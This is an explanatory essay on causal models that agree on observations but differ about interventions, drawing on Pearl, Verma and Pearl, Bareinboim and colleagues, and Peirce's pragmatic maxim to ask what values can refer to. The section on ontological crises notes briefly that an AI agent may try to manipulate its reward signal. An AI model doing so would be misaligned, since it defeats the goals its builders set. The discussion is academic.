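# Causal models that predict the same observations but disagree about actions: what they show about the meaning of values

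## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle drops and a storm becomes more likely, so someone who watches only the needle can forecast storms fairly well. But moving the needle by hand neither brings a storm nor prevents one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to distinguish causes from mere correlations. Air pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm. If an experimenter sets the needle without regard to the pressure, for instance at random, the correlation between needle and storm disappears.

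Suppose someone has the mechanism backwards and believes that the barometer's needle changes the air pressure, which then brings the storm. As long as nobody touches the barometer, this person can make the same predictions as a meteorologist about how many days will be stormy and how likely a storm is after a low reading. They disagree only about what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand. The meteorologist's view is called the *pressure model* here, and the backwards one the *needle model*.

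If two causal models predict the same observations and differ only in their predictions about actions, could a value be about something that differs between them? Or are they, where values are concerned, the same model written in two ways?

### World models, utilities and ontological crises

An *agent* is any person or thing that acts to reach a goal. A *world model* is an agent's representation of how the world works, which the agent uses to compute what to expect. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term "world model" loosely. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is or what it should predict. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines the term broadly. Anything a system has learned about the structure or state of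 its surroundings, or how they change, counts as a world model if it helps the system understand, predict or decide.

That definition covers systems with quite different abilities. An action-conditioned model, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the agent is about to take. An action-unconditioned model, such as one that learns from ordinary video to predict the next frame, leaves out the current action. Zhu notes that such a model averages over the behaviour in its training data, which limits its use for planning.

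Including the action as an input to the model helps but may not be enough. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes predicting what follows an action from predicting the action's causal effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter checks the air pressure and then freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match it. Storms will still follow low settings, even though the needle has no effect on the weather.

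A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) adds one to a causal model by making one variable the utility and defining it as a function of the values that the model's variables take. This is a *utility on outcomes*. For someone who wants calm weather, it could give 1 to a day without a storm and 0 to a day with one. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that its world model gives that outcome under the action, then adds the results. It picks the action with the highest total. The world model therefore supplies both the probabilities and the variables used to define the agent's goal.

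That dependence on vocabulary causes trouble when the agent replaces its model, because the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an *ontological crisis*, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a particular temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. In a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent cannot score a state of the world until it has translated its utility function. Defining utility on the agent's sense inputs alone would avoid the problem, since changing the model does not change those inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to the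 world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, are more reassuring about human values. They observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, so human values can survive a radical change in the underlying physics.

The crisis looks mild between the pressure model and the needle model because both contain pressure, a needle and storms, and a goal about storms carries over word for word. The models differ in the direction of one arrow, and explaining exactly what that arrow means requires some formal concepts.

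### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graphs in this report are acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The *parents* of $Y$ are the variables with arrows pointing into $Y$. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that one variable may be a direct cause of another in a small graph, but no longer be one after the modeller adds a variable that carries the influence between them.

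Let $Z$ be the air pressure, $X$ the needle's reading and $Y$ the storm. Each is either 1 (low pressure, low reading, storm) or 0 (high pressure, high reading, calm). The graph of the pressure model is $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, and the graph of the needle model is $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$.

A table of probabilities does not determine which way the arrows in a causal model point. The computer scientist Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives a two-variable example. One can write the joint probabilities of fire and smoke with an arrow from fire to smoke or, using Bayes' rule, with the arrow reversed, even though everyone knows that clearing the smoke will not stop the fire. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences, as these two do, are called *Markov equivalent*. To carry causal information, arrows need a meaning beyond probabilistic dependence, and in Pearl's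 account structural equations provide it.

A *structural causal model*, in the definition of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts. There are background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. There are the variables that the model explains. And for each explained variable there is one function, which computes its value from its parents and its background inputs. For the barometer, the pressure model could be these three equations:

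$$
\begin{aligned}
Z &:= U_Z \\
X &:= Z \ \text{ if } U_X = 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 1 - Z \\
Y &:= 1 \ \text{ if } U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7\,Z, \ \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $U_Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $U_X$ equals 1 one time in ten, $U_Y$ is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the three are independent. So half of all days have low pressure (chosen to keep the arithmetic easy), the needle misreports the pressure one day in ten, and a storm breaks on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. Pearl compares the equations to assignments in a programming language. Each line sets the variable on its left from the values on its right, and not the reverse. We can solve the second line for $Z$, but that does not make the needle a cause of the pressure.

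If one draws the background inputs many times, solves the equations each time and tallies the results, the tally approaches the model's *observational distribution*, the probabilities it gives to what anyone sees when nobody interferes. Because the background inputs are independent, this distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

$$P(x, y, z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

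### Seeing and doing

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ *conditional on* $x$, defined as $P(x,y)/P(x)$. It is the share of cases with $x$ that also have $y$. Over a thousand days at the gloomy spot, the needle is low on 450 of the 500 low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 50 of the 500 high-pressure days. Storms break on 360 of those 450 days and on 5 of those 50. So 365 of the 500 days with a low needle are stormy, and $P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.73$. The probability of a storm is 0.17 on days with a high needle and 0.45 over all days.

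An *intervention*, which Pearl writes $do(X=x)$, sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. To model this, we replace the equation for $X$ with $X := x$ and leave every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If someone instead pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat will cook differently, but the gas knob will stay where it was. Pearl makes the same contrast with a garden sprinkler. A person who sees it running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, unless they have just switched it on themselves.

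In graphs whose background inputs are independent, a short formula turns the observational distribution into the result of an intervention. It is the *truncated factorisation*. If $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of variable $V_i$, then

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(V_j = v)) = \prod_{i \neq j} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

for every combination of values in which $V_j$ equals $v$, and zero for every other combination. The product is the ordinary one with a single factor missing, the factor that described how $V_j$ used to respond to its parents.

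For a finger that pushes the needle low, the factor $P(x \mid z)$ drops out, and what remains is $P(z)\,P(y \mid z)$. Summing over the two values of the pressure gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

The overall chance of a storm is 0.45. Seeing a low barometer needle raises that chance to 0.73, but setting the needle low leaves it at 0.45.

A drug can be associated with higher survival and still lower survival if everyone takes it. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical case in which doctors give a drug mostly to patients who have a natural resistance to the disease. Among people who happen to take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. An official who recommended the drug to everyone because of the observed survival rates would therefore cause deaths.

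The formula depends on the background inputs being independent, which means the graph must leave out no common cause. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem of a missing common cause with a game in which two dice roll out of sight and the players learn only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If somebody misreports the sum as 2, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6. Neither number causes the other, but both depend on the same dice, and a graph with only the sum, the difference and ordinary arrows cannot represent both facts.

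### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining covers *counterfactuals*, which are questions about what would have happened in the same case if something had been set differently. The notation $Y_{X=1}$ stands for the value $Y$ would have had under $do(X=1)$.

| Level | Notation | Question about the barometer | Answer in the pressure model |
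|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | The needle is low. How likely is a storm? | 0.73 |
| Doing | $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | Someone pushes the needle low. How likely is a storm? | 0.45 |
| Imagining | $P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0)$ | The needle was high and the day was calm. Would a storm have come had someone pushed the needle low? | No (probability 0) |

To answer the counterfactual question, we first use what happened (a high needle, a calm day) to narrow down the background inputs, then replace the equation for the needle, and then solve the equations again with the same inputs. In the pressure model, the needle does not appear in the equation for the storm, so the day would still have been calm.

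Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* states that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot work out what will happen if it doubles a price from sales records alone, because customers may behave differently under the new price. A controlled experiment cannot determine how a particular patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can observe the same patient under both conditions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, information from lower levels almost never determines the answers to higher-level questions.

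### Two criteria

Models are *observationally equivalent* if they have the same observational distribution. They are *interventionally equivalent*, relative to a stated set of interventions, if they predict the same result for every intervention in that set. With suitable numbers, the needle model and the pressure model are observationally equivalent, but they are not interventionally equivalent if the set includes setting the needle by hand. This gives two candidate rules for what a value could be about.

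Under the *predictive criterion*, models with the same observational distribution do not differ in anything values can refer to. Under the *action criterion*, models differ in what values can refer to only if some admitted intervention has different results in them.

The action criterion is in the spirit of Charles Sanders Peirce's pragmatic maxim, according to which the meaning of an idea lies in its conceivable practical effects. No single work states the two rules together. The do-operator and the three levels come from causal inference, and the worry about carrying goals from one model to another comes from the work on ontological crises. Combining them into a test of what values can refer to is an inference from that material.

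The predictive criterion treats the pressure model and the needle model as one model for the purposes of value. The action criterion allows them to count as two but doesn't require it. Its "only if" makes a difference in what some action would do necessary for a difference in what values can refer to, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. The result also depends on which interventions are admitted. Suppose nobody could touch the needle or the pressure, and people could only make or break storms directly. In both models a storm has no effect on the pressure or the needle, so the two would agree about every admitted intervention, and the action criterion would merge them too.

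## How can two causal models agree on every observation and disagree about actions?

A smaller example than the barometer makes the disagreement easier to calculate and adds a decision. Suppose a survey of a town's adults records whether each person walks regularly ($X=1$) or not ($X=0$), and whether that person sleeps well ($Y=1$) or badly ($Y=0$). Half of the adults walk regularly. Of the walkers, 90% sleep well, and of the others, 90% sleep badly. As shares of the whole town:

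| | Sleeps well | Sleeps badly |
|---|---|---|
| Walks regularly | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Does not | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Several causal models fit this table. In *model A*, walking improves sleep. In *model B*, good sleep gives people the energy to walk. In *model C*, neither affects the other, and both depend on something the survey left out, such as regular working hours ($H$). People with regular hours walk to work and mostly sleep well, while people without them don't walk and mostly sleep badly.

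To write the models as equations, let $U$ be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let $N$ be an independent background input that equals 1 with probability 0.1. The expression $v \oplus N$ means $v$ if $N=0$ and $1-v$ if $N=1$.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & X := U, \quad Y := X \oplus N \\
\text{B:}\quad & Y := U, \quad X := Y \oplus N \\
\text{C:}\quad & H := U, \quad X := H, \quad Y := H \oplus N
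\end{aligned}
$$

In model A, half of the town walks and 90% of the walkers sleep well, so 45% of the town does both. In model B, half of the town sleeps well and 90% of the good sleepers walk, which also gives 45%. In model C, half of the town has regular hours, all of those people walk, and 90% of them sleep well, which gives 45% again. The models also agree on how many people only walk, only sleep well, or do neither. A survey of walking and sleep, however large, therefore cannot distinguish between the models.

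### The same utility, opposite choices

Suppose someone persuades a randomly chosen resident to start walking regularly, which is the intervention $do(X=1)$. In model A, $Y$ becomes $1 \oplus N$, and the resident sleeps well with probability 0.9. In model B, $X$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$, so the probability stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 in model C, where sleep depends on working hours, which walking does not change.

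Intervening on sleep distinguishes model B from model C. If a pill guarantees good sleep, the probability that the resident walks rises to 0.9 in model B and stays at 0.5 in models A and C. If nobody could influence sleep directly, B and C would predict the same result for every available action.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that no formula that takes only the observational distribution as input can always return the effect of an intervention. Given the table above, the formula would have to return 0.9 if A is true and 0.5 if B is true, but a formula gives only one output for each input. Thomas uses this to argue against the idea that AI models trained on enough data converge on a single representation of reality. A representation could fit all passive data and still not contain the answer to a question about actions.

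To turn the disagreement into a choice, suppose the resident values good sleep at 1 and minds the effort of walking at 0.2. The utility function is

$$u = Y - 0.2X$$

and its expected value is the probability of sleeping well minus 0.2 times the probability of walking.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
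| $P(X=1 \mid do(Y=1))$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility if nobody interferes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of $do(X=1)$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility of $do(X=0)$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A resident who believes model A should walk, and one who believes B or C should not. The utility function is the same in every column, and so is the expected utility if nobody interferes. Some errors lose more utility than others. If A is true, a resident who stays at home because they believe C gets 0.1 instead of 0.7. If C is true, a resident who walks because they believe A gets 0.3 instead of 0.5.

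### Which graphs can imitate each other?

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when two causal graphs have this kind of tie. They call two graphs equivalent if, whatever probabilities someone attaches to one of them, some choice of probabilities for the other gives the same joint distribution, and the reverse also holds. Their test needs no probabilities at all. Two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have

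- the same *adjacencies*, meaning that arrows join the same pairs of variables, in whichever direction; and
- the same *unshielded colliders*, where a collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, as in $a \rightarrow b \leftarrow c$, and it is unshielded if no arrow joins $a$ and $c$.

The rule is still standard. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of methods for inferring causal graphs from data, uses it to characterise Markov equivalence.

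The barometer shows how it works. The needle model is a chain, $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, from the needle through the pressure to the storm. The pressure model is a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. They have the same adjacencies and no colliders, so the rule makes them equivalent. The algebra takes one step. The chain's joint distribution is $P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z)$, and since $P(x)\,P(z \mid x)$ and $P(z)\,P(x \mid z)$ both equal $P(x,z)$,

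$$P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

The right-hand side is the fork's distribution. The same equation also gives the numbers that make the two barometer models observationally equivalent. In the needle model, the needle is low half the time, the pressure matches the needle nine times in ten, and storms depend on pressure as before. If someone pushes the needle low, the probability of a storm is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$ in this model, compared with 0.45 in the pressure model.

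The collider $X \rightarrow Z \leftarrow Y$ has the same adjacencies but fails the second condition. Its distribution is $P(x)\,P(y)\,P(z \mid x, y)$, which makes the needle and the storm independent whatever the probabilities. Storms follow 73% of low readings and 17% of high ones, so the barometer data rule the collider out. The two causes in a collider usually become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, two fair coins are independent, but if a bell rings only when they match, anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin knows the other.

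A collider requires three variables, so a model with only two cannot contain one. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) point out in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* that both causal directions between two dependent variables belong to the same Markov equivalence class, because there is no conditional independence to check.

Recording a third variable can help. Suppose the survey also asks about street noise, which worsens sleep and has no other connection to walking. In model A, walking and noise both affect sleep, making it a collider, so walkers and non-walkers live on equally noisy streets. In model B, noise worsens sleep and bad sleep reduces walking, so walkers live on quieter streets. Passive data could therefore distinguish A from B. It still couldn't distinguish A from C, even though they have different implications for whether to walk. In both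 models, walking and noise are independent overall but dependent among people who sleep equally well.

The abstract of Verma and Pearl's paper describes two models as equivalent if no experiment could distinguish them. Read literally, this would mean A and B are not equivalent, since a trial that assigned people to walk would tell them apart. But the paper's formal definition compares only probability distributions, so "experiment" has to mean collecting more data without intervening. Verma and Pearl add that their criterion separates the features of a model that data can support from those that serve "merely for representational convenience". By that standard, the direction of the arrow between walking and sleep is a convenience. This comes close to the predictive criterion, although they were writing about what data can support and made no claim about values.

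### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that three-way ties like the one between A, B and C are the normal case. The theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. For a given structural causal model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model with the same variables that agrees with the given model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. If doing collapsed to seeing, we could work out the effect of every action from correlations alone.

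According to the theorem, collapse almost never happens, in the technical sense that the models in which any level collapses form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of having a collapse, just as a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly one half. Models with a collapse do exist, however. For example, if $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ copies it, experiments settle every counterfactual.

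The "almost" applies only to the step from doing to imagining, not to the step from seeing to doing. Bareinboim and colleagues show that every structural causal model has a rival with the same observational distribution but different results for some intervention. When the variables in the original model depend on one another, the rival they build has a single hidden cause that drives all the observed variables, and none of those variables affects another. Model C is this kind of rival to model A.

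A treatment can affect recovery even when the two are statistically independent, so a model with a causal effect and a model without one can predict the same observations. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment $X$ and recovery $Y$, both determined by two fair coins $U_1$ and $U_2$. In the first model, $X$ copies $U_1$ and $Y$ copies $U_2$, so treatment has no effect. In the second, patients get the treatment exactly when the coins match, and recovery copies $U_1$, except that a patient with $U_1=0$ and $U_2=1$ recovers if treated. That patient's coins don't match, so they never get the treatment unless someone intervenes. In both models, all four combinations of treatment and recovery are equally common, which makes the two independent. But if a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

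Some statisticians have objected to arguments based on measure because the result depends on which measure one picks. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version that uses topology instead, in which models count as close when the probabilities they give are close. They show that the cases in which experimental results determine all counterfactuals form a *meager* set, which is too thin to contain any open region. Open regions correspond to the hypotheses that statistical tests can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable if, for some sequence of tests, the chance of accepting it approaches certainty when it is true and stays below a fixed limit when it is false. So even unlimited experiments could not verify an assumption strong enough to justify every inference from experiments to counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard also find no cases in which observations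 determine all the effects of actions.

Observations still narrow the possibilities. An inequality from Ibeling and Icard's proof holds for every model of the walking survey:

$$P(X=1, Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) \;\le\; P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0)$$

If everyone in the town walked, nothing would change for the half who already walk, and those of them who sleep well make up 0.45 of the town. We don't know how the other half would sleep, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.5. The probability of sleeping well under $do(X=1)$ is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95, and the expected utility of walking is between 0.25 and 0.75. By the same reasoning, the expected utility of not walking is between 0.05 and 0.55. These ranges overlap, and models A and C show that either choice can have the higher expected utility.

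### What a known graph adds

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. It rules out inferences from observations alone, and much of the field studies what else one has to assume. Often a graph is enough, because it determines which number from the same data answers the question. Someone who knows that A has the right graph can take the effect of walking directly from the table, as $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.9$, while someone who knows that B has the right graph would use $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = 0.5$.

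In this example, adding a question about working hours to the survey would not settle whether A or C is right. Everyone with regular hours walks and nobody else does, so the survey would include no one who has regular hours but doesn't walk. Sleep would be associated with both, and we couldn't tell which of them matters. Causal inference from observations usually requires *positivity*, which means that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If a few people with regular hours drove to work, comparing their sleep with the walkers' would help.

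Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits how much information someone lacks when they have only the observations. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a model's answers to a class of questions. The gap between seeing and doing is the extra length needed to print the results of interventions when the program already has the observational distribution as input.

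One of Emadi's constructions arranges ten variables in a tree. The root is a fair coin, and every other variable copies its parent. Whatever the shape of the tree, observers see ten zeros half the time and ten ones the other half. If someone sets one variable to 0, that variable and everything downstream of it become 0, while the rest still follow the coin. Ten labelled variables can form $10^9$ such trees. They all have the same observational distribution, and identifying the right one takes about 30 bits of information.

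Emadi's main result uses a denser network. With $n$ binary variables, the description of the observations can stay at a constant length while the number of extra bits needed to describe the results of single-variable interventions grows with $n^2$. With 21 variables, the construction gives $2^{100}$ models with the same observational distribution. No method that uses only passive data, however much, can recover all the intervention results with a probability above $2^{-100}$. Ten well-chosen interventions are enough to recover them if each one reveals its full resulting distribution.

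In these extreme cases, all the variables always have the same value unless someone interferes. Emadi shows that the gap shrinks under more ordinary conditions. If positivity holds, the noises are independent and the graph is known, the gap falls to a constant. If the graph is unknown but every conditional independence in the data reflects the graph rather than a numerical coincidence (*faithfulness*), the gap grows at most in proportion to $n \log n$. Hidden common causes can leave a gap proportional to $n$ even if the observed graph is known. For values, this means that the predictive criterion can discard far more than the direction of one arrow, since all $2^{100}$ of Emadi's models would count as the same model under it.

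### Choosing a direction without intervening

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often pick a causal direction without an experiment. They have to rule out some possible mechanisms to do this, because any table of two variables can arise in either direction. Ni shows this by drawing $X$ from its overall frequencies, then using an independent random number to choose $Y$ with the right conditional probabilities. Starting with $Y$ and choosing $X$ the same way produces the same table.

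One common assumption is that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise that does not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Y$ is $X$ plus independent noise that is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predicting $Y$ from $X$ leaves an error with the same spread whatever $X$ is. But the error in predicting $X$ from $Y$ depends on $Y$, because $X$ is almost certain when $Y$ is close to 0 or 2 but could be anywhere in its range when $Y$ is 1. The error is therefore independent of the predictor only in the causal direction. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, the error is independent of the predictor in both directions, so it can't be used to tell which variable is the cause.

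Other assumptions can replace this one. Ni reports that linear Gaussian models become identifiable if every variable has noise of the same variance, because an effect then varies more than its cause. But this depends on the units, since recording one variable in minutes instead of hours can make the noise variances unequal without changing what causes what. Nonlinear relationships with additive noise, $Y = f(X) + \text{noise}$, usually have an identifiable direction too, because a model of the same form rarely fits from $Y$ to $X$.

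It is hard to check how often such assumptions hold in practice. Brogueira and Figueiredo describe only one widely accepted collection of real cause-and-effect pairs for testing these methods. It has 108 pairs, such as the altitude and temperature of cities. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise a very substantive assumption in general, and a less natural one for discrete variables like those in the walking survey.

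Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, extended the additive-noise approach to discrete data. For variables with a fixed number of values, their addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With two values, adding 1 switches between them, so $Y := X \oplus N$ is an additive-noise model. Their method checks whether such a model fits in each direction, and if it fits in only one, it selects that direction. They prove that models which fit both ways are rare, but one exception is when all values of the cause are equally common and the effect is a one-to-one function of the cause plus noise. The walking example meets both conditions, so the method outputs "I do not know (both directions possible)".

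A better test would not help, because the table is symmetric. Swapping the labels "walks" and "sleeps well" reverses the correct answer but leaves the four numbers in place, so a test that looks only at the numbers must give the same answer before and after the swap. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2025) uses entropy to measure how complex a causal model is, but this cannot distinguish models A and B either. They are equally complex, because each needs one fair coin and one input that equals 1 a tenth of the time.

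The symmetry is special to this example, and a small change removes it. Suppose that 80% of a second town walks and that sleep depends on walking as before. Now 74% of the town sleeps well, and an additive-noise model fits only from walking to sleep, so the method would select A over B. Model B could still produce the second town's table if its noise depended on how well people sleep, so only an assumption about mechanisms counts against it. Model C could produce the same table without unusual noise if 80% of the town had regular hours. The method would then wrongly identify walking as the cause of good sleep.

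### Data from several places

Comparing the two towns gives a different kind of evidence:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Share who walk | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of walkers who sleep well | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of non-walkers who sleep well | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share who sleep well | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Share of good sleepers who walk | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Share of bad sleepers who walk | 0.10 | 0.31 |

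Model A uses the first three rows, only one of which changes between the towns, while Model B uses the last three, which all change. To explain the second town, someone who believes Model B has to assume that people there sleep better and also respond differently to good and bad sleep, by exactly the amounts that keep the second and third rows fixed.

This comparison assumes that causes and mechanisms vary independently. What makes people walk can differ from town to town without changing how walking affects sleep. In *Causal de Finetti*, Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) turn this assumption into a theorem about *exchangeable* data, whose probability doesn't depend on their order. Brogueira and Figueiredo illustrate exchangeability with two urns that hold different mixtures of black and white balls. Someone secretly picks an urn by tossing a coin, then draws balls from it, returning each one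 before drawing the next. The order of the colours doesn't affect their probability, but the draws are not independent, because each ball gives evidence about which urn was picked.

A town whose walking rate is unknown is like the secretly chosen urn. Guo and colleagues look at what we can learn about the next resident from earlier ones. If we already know which earlier residents walk, learning how they sleep doesn't help us predict whether the next one walks if walking causes sleep. It does help if sleep causes walking, because their sleep is evidence of how well people in that town sleep in general. The two causal directions therefore predict different patterns across people, and passive data can distinguish them. The data must come from several towns, because within a single town the rates are fixed and residents look like independent draws.

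Whether A and B are observationally equivalent therefore depends on what counts as an observation. They are equivalent if the observations are residents of one town, but not if the observations cover many towns and causes and mechanisms vary independently across them. In that case, the predictive criterion no longer merges A and B. Model C is harder to exclude. Guo and colleagues note that exchangeable data do not allow any finer distinctions among models with hidden common causes. If the share of people with regular hours varies between towns, model C still matches model A in every town. Data from many towns could rule out B but would leave both A and C, so the resident would still not know whether to walk.

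## What does Peirce's pragmatic maxim say about two such models?

A survey of one town cannot distinguish models A and B, yet a resident who believes A should walk and one who believes B should not. Peirce's pragmatic maxim is a rule for checking whether two beliefs like these really differ or only sound different. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce argued that to understand an idea fully, we should be able to recognise and define it, and also list the effects we think its object has, counting only those that could conceivably matter in practice. Our idea of those effects is "the whole of our conception of the object".

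Peirce argues that someone who believes something has a habit, a rule for how to act when the occasion comes. If two beliefs lead to the same rule, they are one belief in different words, just as a tune in another key is still the same tune. The rules must match in every circumstance that might occur, however unlikely. Since people act to get results that someone can perceive, every real difference in meaning consists in "a possible difference of practice".

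Peirce applied the maxim to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that consecrated bread and wine literally become flesh and blood while keeping every property that the senses can detect. He argued that we can mean nothing by "wine" except something with certain effects on our senses, so calling a thing blood when it has all the sensible effects of wine is jargon. Catholics and Protestants who agree about those effects therefore have no real disagreement about the bread and wine. He likewise thought that whether a force *is* an acceleration or *causes* one is only a question of which words to prefer.

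Peirce did not write about causal graphs, so we have to infer how his maxim applies to models A and B. They seem to express different beliefs, because they imply different rules for action for someone who wants to sleep well. But an example in the same 1878 paper makes this conclusion less certain.

### The diamond that nobody scratches

Peirce wrote that to call a thing hard is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up. He said it would not be false to call this diamond soft. He thought we could even say that all hard things are soft until something touches them, and that they harden as the pressure increases. In his view, this would arrange the facts clumsily but get none of them wrong. He held that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is "not a question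 of fact".

This is hard to reconcile with the argument about habits a few pages earlier, where Peirce counts circumstances however improbable they are. He seems to have been somewhat uncomfortable with it himself. Near the end of the paper he says it probably makes no difference whether a stone on the dark ocean floor is brilliant, but adds that somebody may fish it up tomorrow.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, Albert Atkin explains the problem through the grammar of conditionals. In 1878 Peirce stated meanings as sentences about what *will* happen, such as "if someone rubs this stone with a knife, the knife will not scratch it". If nobody ever rubs the stone, no evidence can count against that sentence or the opposite one. His later sentences are about what *would* happen if someone rubbed it, and these can be true of a stone that nobody touches. Atkin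 connects the change to Peirce's view of possibility. In the 1870s, Peirce took "this is possible" to mean only that we don't know this to be false. From about 1896 he held that possibilities, which he called "would-bes", are real regardless of what anyone knows.

Peirce returned to the diamond in 1905. Gary Richmond quotes two passages from that year in a 2014 exchange with Phyllis Chiasson on a Peirce mailing list. In one, Peirce admits that he had gone too far and now calls it a real fact that the diamond would resist pressure. In the other, which is more guarded, he still accepts that the diamond's hardness is a question of naming, but not *merely* of naming, because to name a thing is to classify it, and a classification can be true or false. He also changes the question to whether it would have been wise to adopt a plan that depended on the diamond resisting a scratch. Haack (2009),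 in *The Meaning of Pragmatism*, reads the 1905 position as a plain reversal, in which the diamond really is hard if rubbing would not have scratched it.

The walking survey can produce a case like Peirce's diamond. Suppose one resident never walked regularly, always slept badly, and has since died. In model A, sleep is $Y := X \oplus N$, so this person's $N$ was 0, and with the same $N$ they would have slept well if they had walked. In model B, walking does not appear in the equation for sleep, so they would have slept badly even if they had walked. By Peirce's 1878 standard, the choice between these answers is a matter of wording, but by his 1905 standard, at least one of them is false. His revised question also has a numerical answer. With good sleep worth 1 and the effort of walking subtracting 0.2, taking up walking would have raised this person's utility from 0 to 0.8 if A is true,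 and lowered it to −0.2 if B is true.

The diamond is an easier case in one respect, because people have tried to scratch many other diamonds. If nobody has ever persuaded a resident to walk, we can't compare the untested resident with a tested one.

### Meaning as the result of an experiment

In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) renamed his doctrine "pragmaticism" and tied meaning more closely to experiments. He wrote that a typical experimenter will take any assertion to mean that if someone carries out a certain procedure, a certain experience will follow. An experiment, as he describes it, requires more than watching, because the experimenter picks out some objects, does something that changes them, and then perceives how the world reacts.

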